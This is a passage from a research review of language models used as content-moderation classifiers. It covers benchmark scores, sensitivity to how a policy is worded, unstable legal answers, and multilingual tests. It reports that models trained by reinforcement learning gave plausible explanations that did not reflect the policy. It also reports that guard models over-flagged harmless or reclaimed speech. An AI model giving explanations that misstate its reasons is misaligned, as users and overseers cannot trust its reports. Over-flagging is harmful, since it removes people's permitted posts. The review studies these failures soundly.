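Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral are guard models, trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard learned a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy instead raised its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it derives from. Shieldstral accepts any policy. It caught all but one of the unsafe posts but also flagged a third of the harmless ones, partly because the researchers asked it about ten labels separately and counted a post as unsafe if any answer passed the default threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but also lowered recall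 somewhat.

### How much the F1 of 0.60 can support

The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall is wide, about 47% to 82%, because the test included only 24 unsafe posts. Gemini and Gemma each caught 16 of them, so the gap between their F1 scores is due to nine false alarms. Bluesky caught three, and the difference between its result and Gemini's is too large to attribute to chance.

Twelve of the 1,000 Random posts appear to have been dropped before Bluesky was scored, including three unsafe posts and three of the platform's six flags. According to the paper's description of the data, the platform flagged 0.6% of the Random posts and the annotators judged 2.7% unsafe, which would be 6 and 27 posts. If all six flags were correct, the platform's recall would be 22%. The published recall is 12%, which fits three correct flags among 24 unsafe posts, and a later table gives the platform's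 flagging rate as 0.3%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With six correct flags and 27 unsafe posts, Bluesky's F1 would have been 0.36. Gemini would probably still lead, but by much less than the nearly threefold difference that the paper reports.

F1 also doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly missed harmful posts or wrongly flagged harmless ones, a difference that matters to users. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts, whereas 13 of Gemini's 29 flags were wrong. A platform that wants to avoid mislabelling people's posts could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower F1.

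Gemini's F1 of 0.60 means it matched the final labels about as well as the two annotators first matched each other on the Random posts. They initially disagreed on 31 of these posts. Even if both had flagged all 27 posts finally labeled unsafe, their positive agreement, which is the same measure as F1, would have been 54 ÷ (54 + 31) = 0.64, and their kappa about 0.62. Their overall kappa of 0.813 pools all four sets, including the Safe posts, on which they never disagreed. However, Gemini was compared with labels the annotators had discussed, which are an easier target than one person's first judgment.

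None of the annotators was a Bluesky reviewer. They judged 16.3% of the Moderated posts to be safe, but the benchmark can't show whether Bluesky mislabelled these posts or the researchers understood the labels differently. The comparison with Bluesky therefore measures how closely each system follows the researchers' reading of the policy.

On the Moderated posts, Gemini, GPT, Gemma and Qwen all reached an F1 of 0.92, but flagging every post would score 0.91. The Near-moderated posts are a better test, since flagging every post would score only about 0.51. Gemini reached 0.83 on them, which shows that it can find many violations that Bluesky missed. Bluesky necessarily scored zero on this set, because the researchers chose only posts that it had not labelled.

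### Stable decisions and disputed ones

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's and Qwen's decisions changed as the policy became more detailed. On the Random posts, 95% of Gemma's decisions and 96% of Qwen's stayed the same at all four levels of detail. Most of these posts are plainly harmless, so few decisions were likely to change. Gemma's decisions changed on the other 5%, about 49 posts, which is more than the 38 it flagged under the full policy. The level of detail therefore made a considerable difference to people whose posts were borderline.

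Different models also tended to agree with each other. On the Moderated posts, where agreement was lowest, Gemma and Qwen scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays higher than kappa when one answer dominates. The researchers then asked each model to explain its decisions and quote the parts of the policy that supported them. Gemma never quoted 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen never quoted 47.5%. The policy also covers matters outside this set's nine labels, such as copyright and spam, and the models chose their quotations after they had decided, so these figures don't show that the models ignored half of the policy.

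The quotations are more useful for seeing how two models disagree. In many cases Gemma called a post "rude" and quoted the definition, while Qwen called it safe and quoted an exception. Gemma classified a post that said punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie as a threat, while Qwen classified it as a political opinion, and each quoted a passage that supported its decision.

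Two authors reviewed these disputed cases and chose Gemma's decision, Qwen's, both or neither as better. Their kappa was 0.27. On the posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. People also disagreed about the cases on which the models disagreed, much as Reddit moderators disagree mostly about rules that depend on context.

### Context, exceptions and in-group speech

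Lu and colleagues used platforms' public rules to build a benchmark that tests each step of a decision separately, which shows where models go wrong. They tested ten models, the newest from early 2026, on posts that combine an image with text, and scored two trained experts on a sample of the same tasks. The scores below are F1 averaged over the possible answers, except in the last row, which gives the share of posts resolved correctly in every context.

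| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which single conditions a post meets | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Identify how conditions interact, such as an exception overriding a ban | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Resolve the same post correctly under different audiences and purposes | 35% | 84% |

Models were best at recognising what a post shows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.83 on conditions about content, 0.72 on setting and 0.67 on purpose. The gap was widest for LLaVAGuard, a guard model for images, which had the highest content score (0.84) but scored zero on recognising that one rule overrides another. Training a model to spot harmful material evidently doesn't teach it when a policy allows that material.

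The benchmark in the last row of the table is the closest to what a platform needs. The researchers added an audience, such as children, and a purpose, such as medical education, to posts that lacked information. Claude's average F1 was 0.67 when each context counted separately, but it got every context right for only 35% of posts. A model can therefore apply an educational exception correctly in one case and still wrongly apply it when the purpose changes.

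Writing out the rules and their relations in the prompt did little to help models recognise missing information, changing scores by between −4 and +6 points. Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest models make a decision when they should withhold one, because GPT-5.4 and Claude did very badly on posts where the text alone, the image alone and the two together were all insufficient. But both models also did badly on posts where all three were sufficient, so this tendency can't fully explain the results.

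Slurs are a hard test because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a term of affection within a group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined how models treat reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. They used 300 posts, split equally among the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

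Across the three slurs, agreement between the systems and the community, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where almost every system agreed with the community less than chance would predict and the best reached a kappa of 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, both when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a model designed to screen chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

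Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Reclaimed use doesn't fit that definition, but the model often flagged it as hate, so a badly written policy doesn't explain all of these errors.

Adding definitions to the prompt raised F1 by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four systems and lowered it for two, Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", appeared whichever verdict the model reached, and the more specific observations that models had made without the definitions largely disappeared. For ShieldGemma, a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation reduced the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang see no improvement in the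 model's ability to tell the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests a small improvement, though the model also misses more real insults.

The audit covers models from around 2024, and newer ones may do better. Annotators had to assume that the author of a post belonged to the group. A platform rarely knows this, and the text often doesn't reveal it, so a model without that assumption may have good reason to read an ambiguous post differently. Improving how well models read the text would not solve this problem.

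### Training on expert decisions at Meta

A platform can train a general model on its own experts' decisions instead of relying on instructions alone. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Meta's researchers did this for three tasks from the company's real moderation work. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same case many times and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely. The paper's example prompt includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, which is far more context than most public benchmarks provide.

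Expert labels are slow to obtain. According to the paper, policy writers first label a few hundred examples, then reviewers train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models that had learned by imitation from tens of thousands. In one experiment, training on just the 61 examples on which the original model had given conflicting answers produced an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677.

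Training also made answers more consistent. On one task, it raised the chance that a single answer was correct from 72% to 82%, and the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 answers from 77% to 83%. A single answer after training was therefore almost as accurate as a majority vote.

According to the paper, this method can produce classifiers that surpass average human performance and approach expert accuracy. Its results tables compare training methods and contain no scores for human reviewers, so they don't support that claim. The paper also doesn't explain why F1 is 0.61 in one comparison and 0.87 in another for the same task and base model. Different mixes of violating and harmless posts could produce such a gap. In the lower-scoring comparison, precision was 54%, so nearly half of the flags were wrong.

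The paper also reports problems with the models' explanations. When the researchers rewarded only the correct label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned to imitate worked examples kept a tidy format, but they often gave plausible reasons that fitted the label and weren't based on the policy. To counter this, the researchers added rewards for length and for sound reasoning. Another model or human annotators judged the reasoning against a checklist. On one task, these rewards raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. A platform that sends such explanations to users can't assume that they describe why the model made its decision.

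Reasoning also makes it harder for a platform to adjust the threshold at which it acts. The model has usually reached a conclusion before it states its verdict, so the probability it attaches to the verdict is close to 0 or 1, and raising the threshold has little effect. The researchers had the model make a decision, answer narrower questions about the evidence, and then decide again. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, this raised recall from 5% to 59%.

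### Rules or examples as instructions

Majumdar and colleagues also compared written rules with past decisions as ways to instruct a model. They replaced the longer policy with the label definitions, ten of Bluesky's earlier decisions for each label, and ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label gave the best results. On the Random posts, Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with these examples and 0.60 with the full written policy, a difference of one false alarm. Most open models did worse with examples. Examples also cost more because the model has to process many extra images. Running the whole benchmark cost $113 instead of $41 with Gemini, and about $2,000 instead of $63 with GPT-5.6.

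Models did worst when given examples similar to the post they were judging. Across ten models, the share of harmless Random posts flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones. This is surprising, since a lawyer would look for the most similar case as a precedent.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found the opposite for one of the two fast models they tested, Jev and Laya. These models read ordinary text but return only a choice or a probability, without written reasoning. Mazzoni and Failla gave them a complete set of rules, then added the five most similar past decisions, and measured how often each model picked the right rule or correctly found no violation.

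| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities from PluRule | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule's test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy, with 41 categories | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained between 5 and 22 points, while Laya gained little or nothing on Reddit and still did poorly on Facebook's policy. Part of Jev's gain on Facebook's policy came from naming the right category of hate speech. Jev still flagged about half of the sentences that complied with the policy, down from about two thirds.

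Differences in how the researchers selected examples probably explain much of the conflict between the two papers. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar cases whatever their outcome, so if four of the five were harmless, this suggested that the new post was harmless too. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar cases for every label, so even a harmless post was shown with dozens of similar-looking violations and only ten safe posts. This mix of outcomes gave the model no information about the new post and could easily push it towards flagging.

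It also matters who made the earlier decisions. On Reddit, Jev's examples came from the same communities whose decisions it had to predict, so they could show how those moderators interpret a vague rule. The examples in ModerationBench came from Bluesky, but the reference labels came from the researchers. They thought that about one in six of the Moderated posts needed no label, so a model that learned Bluesky's standard faithfully would have lost points.

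Mazzoni and Failla also ran Jev on ModerationBench, with captions in place of images and no written policy. Giving it examples raised its F1 from 0.73 to 0.79. These scores are not comparable with Gemini's 0.60, because Mazzoni and Failla pooled the four sets, and 30% of the posts were unsafe. The examples carried the researchers' own labels and came from the same pool as the test posts. For a university's post, the examples would tend to be posts by other verified organisations, which were all safe. This makes the task easier than it would be on a live platform.

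A model given only past decisions can also get a misleadingly high score. With five past decisions and no written rules, Jev scored 58.3% on PluRule's test set, slightly above GPT-5.2. But it found the right rule for only 26.5% of violations, and most of its score came from correctly answering that no rule had been broken. With both rules and past decisions, it found the right rule for 43.9% of violations, although its overall score was lower.

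Jev's confidence scores could help a platform decide which cases people should review. On the pooled ModerationBench posts, Jev was at least 80% confident in 72% of cases, and 94% of those decisions were correct, compared with 87% of its decisions overall. On PluRule's test set, 41% of cases met the same threshold, and about a third of those decisions were wrong. Laya's confidence scores were of little use, because its confident decisions on ModerationBench were slightly less accurate than its decisions overall. A platform therefore needs to retest a threshold before applying it to another model or set of rules.

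Models can also learn from examples during training. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to match comments to the rules they break, using decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of independently run communities. The models beat earlier systems and also worked for communities and rules they had not been trained on. This suggests that matching comments to rules is partly a general skill, so a new community could use such models before it has any decisions of its own.

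Users can read written rules before they post, an advantage that none of these scores measures. Past decisions can show a model what moderators mean by "low effort", but they also pass on the moderators' mistakes, and a user who has never seen those decisions can't tell which ones counted against a post. A platform that relies on past decisions could publish them, or use them to find and rewrite vague rules.

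## Experiments that change the wording of the policy

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt, one version of a model and one run, so it doesn't show whose posts would have stayed up if the platform had phrased the same rule differently. To find out, researchers keep the posts the same, change something that shouldn't affect the decisions, and count how many change. They may rephrase the rule, reorder the answer options, change the random seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices) or repeat the test on a later version of the model.

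### Why a small flip rate can matter

Suppose a platform has a language model apply two wordings of a rule to the same 1,000 posts. The model flags 40 posts under each wording, and 25 posts under both.

| | Wording B flags | Wording B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A flags | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Wording A does not flag | 15 | 945 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The decisions match on 970 posts, or 97%. Yet 15 of the 40 people who lost a post under wording A would have kept it under wording B. When two wordings flag equally many posts, a short formula gives this proportion:

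share of flagged posts that the other wording spares = flip rate ÷ (2 × share of posts flagged) = 3% ÷ (2 × 4%) = 37.5%

On a test where the model flags half of the posts, the same 3% flip rate would affect only 3% of the flagged ones. Most of the experiments below use tests with many violations or hard cases. Their flip rates don't carry over directly to a platform, where most posts are plainly harmless and less likely to get a different decision when the wording changes. To measure its own flip rate, a platform has to run the experiment on its own traffic.

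### Paraphrases and swapped options

Small models' decisions can change drastically when the prompt does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave four open models about 200 items from each of three tests, roughly half of them harmful. The prompt asked the model to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Hu then reworded the instruction and, in a separate run, swapped the two letters. Each cell below gives the share of harmless items flagged, then the share of harmful items missed.

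| Model and test | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |

XSTest includes 100 harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama flagged 97 of them under the original prompt and 49 under the paraphrase, so at least 48 decisions changed. Hu reports that the paraphrase preserved the direction of error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, meaning that a model prone to false alarms remained prone to them. Llama's result on XSTest is one of the 11, so the direction of error can stay the same even when many decisions change. Qwen's rates barely moved, but its decisions may still have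 changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

Swapping the option letters reversed the direction of error in four combinations. When flagging became option (B), Gemma flagged much less and OLMo much more. Gemma apparently tends to choose (A) and OLMo (B), whatever the letters stand for. Changing the random seed had little effect, because Hu had the models always pick their most likely answer. Across 25 combinations of model and test, the standard deviation of the error rates over three seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points.

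These models date from around 2024 and are far smaller than the leading ones. The three tests consist of requests to chatbots and short descriptions of actions, but no social media posts. Hu describes the paraphrase only as a reworded instruction, so a small change in meaning could explain some of the difference.

### The same test on newer models

Weng and colleagues ran a stricter version on newer models, with annotators checking every rewording. The models judged the behaviour of AI agents, not posts. Some rewordings changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and some moved exceptions out of the rules they qualify and into a section at the front.

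The table shows how often verdicts changed. The second column is the rerun rate plus the excess flip rate. The excess flip rate is the part of the change due to the wording.

| Model | Identical rerun | Equivalent rewording | Excess, all rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
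| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and DeepSeek were most sensitive to moving the exceptions. This is worrying for moderation because exceptions protect people such as the woman who quotes a slur to condemn it. Gemini was most sensitive to changes in sentence structure, with an excess of 10.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the maximum for any model. Gemini also often returned answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. Counting every such answer as a flip would raise its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

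About one in 18 verdicts from GPT-5.6-sol, the only leading-edge model in the test, changed after a rewording. Its verdicts changed about as often when the prompt stayed the same, so it showed no excess flips. Someone who receives a wrong decision has little reason to care whether the rewording caused it. If all changes are counted, whatever their cause, Claude Haiku was the steadiest of the five models, even though rewording affected it more than it affected either GPT model.

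Subtracting the baseline may also remove too much. Weng and colleagues appear to compare each reworded verdict with the majority verdict of three reruns, which varies less than a single run, but their baseline compares single reruns with each other. Measuring each rerun against the majority would halve the baseline and put GPT-5.6-sol's excess at about 2 percentage points. The true excess is probably between zero and that figure.

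Adding irrelevant metadata to the policy, such as version numbers and review notes, also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures include changes that would have occurred on a rerun with the same wording. The ranking of the models depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess among the four smaller models under the first policy and the highest under the second. A platform therefore can't rely on a test of someone else's policy to choose a stable model.

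In Weng and colleagues' experiments, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the right direction. This is several times the effect of any equivalent rewording. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that the models respond with comparable strength to meaningless rewording and real changes in the policy, and cannot tell them apart. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports that existing guard models for images often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a policy that has changed. Such a model could still do well on a test that only paraphrases the policy.

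### Models that interpret legal texts

Like moderators, courts have to decide whether a written rule covers a particular case, and some American judges have consulted language models when doing so. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline he had installed.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios of this kind. They asked each question in nine forms, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree with the statement that John is covered", and converted each answer to "covered" or "not covered". Models reached the same conclusion under all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

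Some of the forms contain double negatives that also confuse people. Even without the four most troublesome forms, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did better than the others, reaching the same conclusion under at least seven forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios and under at least eight in 68. The other models had at most 70 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Three of them gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

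About 30 people also judged each scenario. GPT-4's answers to the plain question, adjusted with the best possible cut-off, predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The people saw only one form of the question, so the study can't show how much rewording would have changed their answers.

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rephrases the question until the model gives the answer they want. Platform users can't do this because they don't write the prompt, but the platform can. A model moderating posts may also make different decisions when asked whether a post breaks the rules than when asked whether it complies.

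Language models can answer the same hard legal question differently even when its wording doesn't change. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. They put each case to each of three models 20 times, with identical text and the temperature set to zero. Across the repeated runs, Claude 3.5 named different winners in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

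These percentages count a question as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, so they are higher than the rate at which two runs would disagree. When only one answer differs, two runs picked at random would disagree just 10% of the time, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had only one differing answer. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had given different weight to the same arguments, for instance about whether a restriction on speech was broader than necessary. A moderation rule that depends on words such as "excessive" or "gratuitous" leaves similar room for different judgments.

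Claude's greater stability didn't make it more accurate. It agreed with the courts 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, both only slightly better than chance. Such low agreement is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges, but a stable model can give a false impression of certainty. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Random seeds in training and silent updates

Training introduced a similar problem in older moderation systems. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set some of the classifier's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions with comparable accuracy. For 34.2% of the test items, at least two of these versions disagreed.

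That figure grows with the number of versions, since each added version is another chance for disagreement. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of items, which is the number to compare with a flip rate. On a typical disputed item, about five versions disagreed with 30 others. Disagreement was also uneven, affecting about 35% of hostile statements about LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones.

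Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates procedural justice even when the result happens to be correct. Even if any company has to choose some version, and the chosen classifier treats identical posts alike, the company still can't tell a user why this version made the decision rather than an equally accurate one that would have left the post up.

A platform that gives its policy to a finished model depends on the company that updates the model. Kumar and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 and showed how much an update can change enforcement when the rules and the prompt stay the same. To look for such changes over time, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues every two weeks in the summer of 2025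 and recorded which pages each model refused to repeat.

Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. However, each topic had only about ten pages, so the first increase amounts to roughly four pages and the second to two.

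To test whether the increase on abortion was due to chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times each. The model never repeated the page on abortion as asked. It refused "History of abortion" every time, but never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test. A single run can therefore miss a refusal that happens three times out of four, so comparing two dates requires repeated runs on both.

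Refusing to repeat a text differs from judging a post under a written policy, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. The study is therefore better evidence that models change without notice than that their enforcement of any particular rule changes. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that developers use to screen text, changed only when OpenAI publicly updated it, so a provider can evidently keep a moderation service constant if it chooses. Platforms can also run a downloadable model themselves and decide when to replace it.

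### Whether flips fall on the cases that divide experts

The evidence only partly supports the idea that rewording a policy changes just the decisions that experts also dispute. If that were true, rewording would do limited harm, because either outcome would be defensible.

Gomez and colleagues found that their classifiers disagreed more about statements on which human annotators had disagreed, but also disagreed considerably about statements that every annotator had judged the same way. All of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions had divided judges, but each model was unstable on largely different ones. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, and about 12 would be expected by chance. Expert disagreement therefore helps little in predicting which decisions a particular model will change.

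Weng and colleagues tested whether rewording a policy affects clear cases as well as ambiguous ones, using agent records that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. They called a record clear if the two labels matched. The excess flip rate on clear records was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude and 3.7% for DeepSeek. On clear and ambiguous records together it was 3.2%, 3.6% and 3.6%, so rewording affected clear cases nearly as often as ambiguous ones. The researchers chose a sample in which half the records were ambiguous, compared with only about 10% of the full collection. In the full collection's proportions, most of the flips caused by rewording would fall on clear cases.

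In one example, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judging model called the refusal unsafe in every rerun, but changed its verdict to safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. The change in wording therefore corrected a mistake. When a model's verdict on a clear case changes with the wording, the model is sometimes wrong about that case, and the error can occur under either the original wording or the new one.

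A model's confidence is a better guide when it labels content safe than when it labels content unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased the text being judged and kept the policy the same. Across six guard models, labels flipped in under 1% of cases that a model had confidently called safe, but in 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. In the earlier example, even a flip rate of 0.5% among the 960 posts that the model does not flag would add about five flags to the existing 40.

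### What the remedies achieve

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and Weng and colleagues all tested models with the temperature set to zero, the easiest remedy, and the models still gave conflicting answers. Even if engineers removed the remaining variation, rewording the prompt could still change the answer. Hu's models were almost perfectly repeatable, but Llama's false alarms on XSTest still fell by half when the instruction changed.

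Taking a majority vote over several wordings reduces this sensitivity, but only for posts that the model decides the same way under most wordings. Suppose a model flags a post under 80% of all reasonable wordings of a rule. Two wordings picked at random will give different decisions 32% of the time, while two majority votes, each over nine random wordings, will differ only about 4% of the time. If the model flags a post under half of the wordings, the majority votes will differ half the time, just as single wordings do.

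On the insurance contracts, GPT-4's answers to the different forms of the question split five to four in only four of the 138 scenarios, so dropping one form would rarely have changed the majority. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model's answers split five to four in 129, so a vote among them would be almost meaningless. Weng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether voting over equivalent policies makes safety judgments more stable without making them less accurate. Voting can't correct an error that the model makes under every wording.

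Applying all nine wordings to every post also takes nine times as many model calls as applying one. The platform could instead apply the other eight only to posts that the first wording flags. In the example of 1,000 posts, this would add 320 calls to the first 1,000. This protects people from removals that depend on one phrasing, but it doesn't catch violations that the first wording misses.

A split vote is informative, and a platform could send such posts to a person. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the assumption behind Judge Newsom's question, that a contested term has one correct meaning for a model to report. A platform makes the same assumption if it keeps only the winning answer from a vote. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, avoids this assumption with a third label, "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the label marks content whose classification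 may reasonably differ with the context or policy, and a strict platform can treat that content as unsafe.

Hu tested a related approach, in which people review the items a model is least confident about. When people reviewed half of all items, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Few platforms could afford to have people review half of all items, and when people reviewed only a fifth, Gemma's error rate was still 13%.

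Rewriting ambiguous rules addresses one cause of inconsistent decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues' method finds passages that a model interprets in more than one way by comparing labels under two versions of a policy, and detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement among Röttger and colleagues' human annotators. Clearer wording is likely to help models less. Much of the instability that Weng and colleagues measured came from moving exceptions that all three annotators found clear, and rewriting a sentence doesn't help if the model's decision depends on where the sentence appears. Adding detail doesn't guarantee consistency either. In ModerationBench, 4% to 5% of decisions changed at some point as the policy became more detailed. Policy writers therefore need to test a policy's layout as well as its language, and keep the layout fixed once they have chosen it.

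The most radical remedy is to decide without the policy text. *Case as Judge* describes CaseLaw, a system that relies on stored precedents instead. A model called NoteCap condenses each post into its main claim, its topic and its most suspicious passages. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases among 40,000 that have already been decided. It discards any that are not similar enough to the new post and applies the most common label among the rest. If none are similar enough, the post goes to a person.

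Researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu tested CaseLaw on posts that set men and women against each other, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. CaseLaw averaged 85% precision and 84% recall, while a language model given the policy as text scored about 50% on both. The researchers then introduced new exemptions, which changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. CaseLaw's averages fell by less than two points, while a language model using a fixed set of old examples lost about 11 points of precision. This comparison favors CaseLaw, because its library included the experts' new labels and the fixed set did not.

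Decisions based on precedents can still be unstable if a general-purpose model summarizes the posts for comparison. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries, the five closest precedents changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. They never changed with NoteCap, which the researchers had trained on 100,000 annotated posts. The experiment repeated identical posts and didn't test paraphrased ones, which could produce different summaries, retrieve different precedents and receive different decisions.

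CaseLaw also still depends on the written policy. If the relabelled posts were spread evenly, the new exemptions required new labels for about 8,000 cases in the library, and the experts had to apply four written rules to produce them. If the experts disagreed about what an exemption means, the library would contain conflicting precedents. Such conflicts are easier to trace in CaseLaw, though, because it stores a reason with every precedent and can identify which cases determined the decision on a post.

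## Experiments and audits across languages

Translating a policy is an extreme way of rewording it. Facebook applies one set of rules worldwide, so a model may have to apply a rule drafted in English to a post in Arabic or Tamil. Researchers test this in three ways, which people often confuse.

| Test | What changes | Source of the reference labels | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated posts | The language of the post | Copied from the original, usually English | The model understands the same content less well, or the translation is bad |
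| Translated policy | The language of the instructions | The same for both versions | The model follows the rule less well in that language |
| Native posts | Everything about the post, including slang and subject | Native speakers | The model reads the rule differently from the people it affects |

### Translated posts

To build the 29,000-item test in *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate an English collection of chatbot requests and replies into 16 other languages, and gave each translation the label of its English original. They also trained guard models, called PolyGuard, on similar material.

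To check the translations, three speakers of each language judged 50 items in both versions. Their majority verdicts on the original and the translation almost always matched (0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement). Translation therefore seldom changed whether an item seemed harmful, although the same people judged both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. The speakers agreed with one another much less, at 0.46.

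The researchers also compared systems on a second set of texts in English, in translation, and in a version that mixes languages within a text. The table gives F1 scores for five of the systems.

| System | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (larger Qwen version) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MD Judge | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Google's moderation service | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
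| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

MD Judge, a guard model trained on English data, scored half as high on translated texts as on English ones, while Google's service scored almost the same on both. A good score in English evidently doesn't predict a good score in other languages. Most systems did better on texts that mixed English with another language than on translated ones, presumably because the mixed texts keep some English words. The gap between English and other languages also depends on the test. One PolyGuard model scored 7 points lower in other languages than in English on one set of unsafe requests, and 37 points lower on another.

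Translated tests have the advantage of giving every language the same items, so the share of violations is the same and F1 scores are comparable. They can also expose an inconsistency without labels. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) audited Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by asking it the same election questions in ten languages. Copilot's moderation intervened most often in English, while the rate in Dutch, 28%, was among the lowest. The moderation was wrong in at least one of those languages, but the comparison can't identify which.

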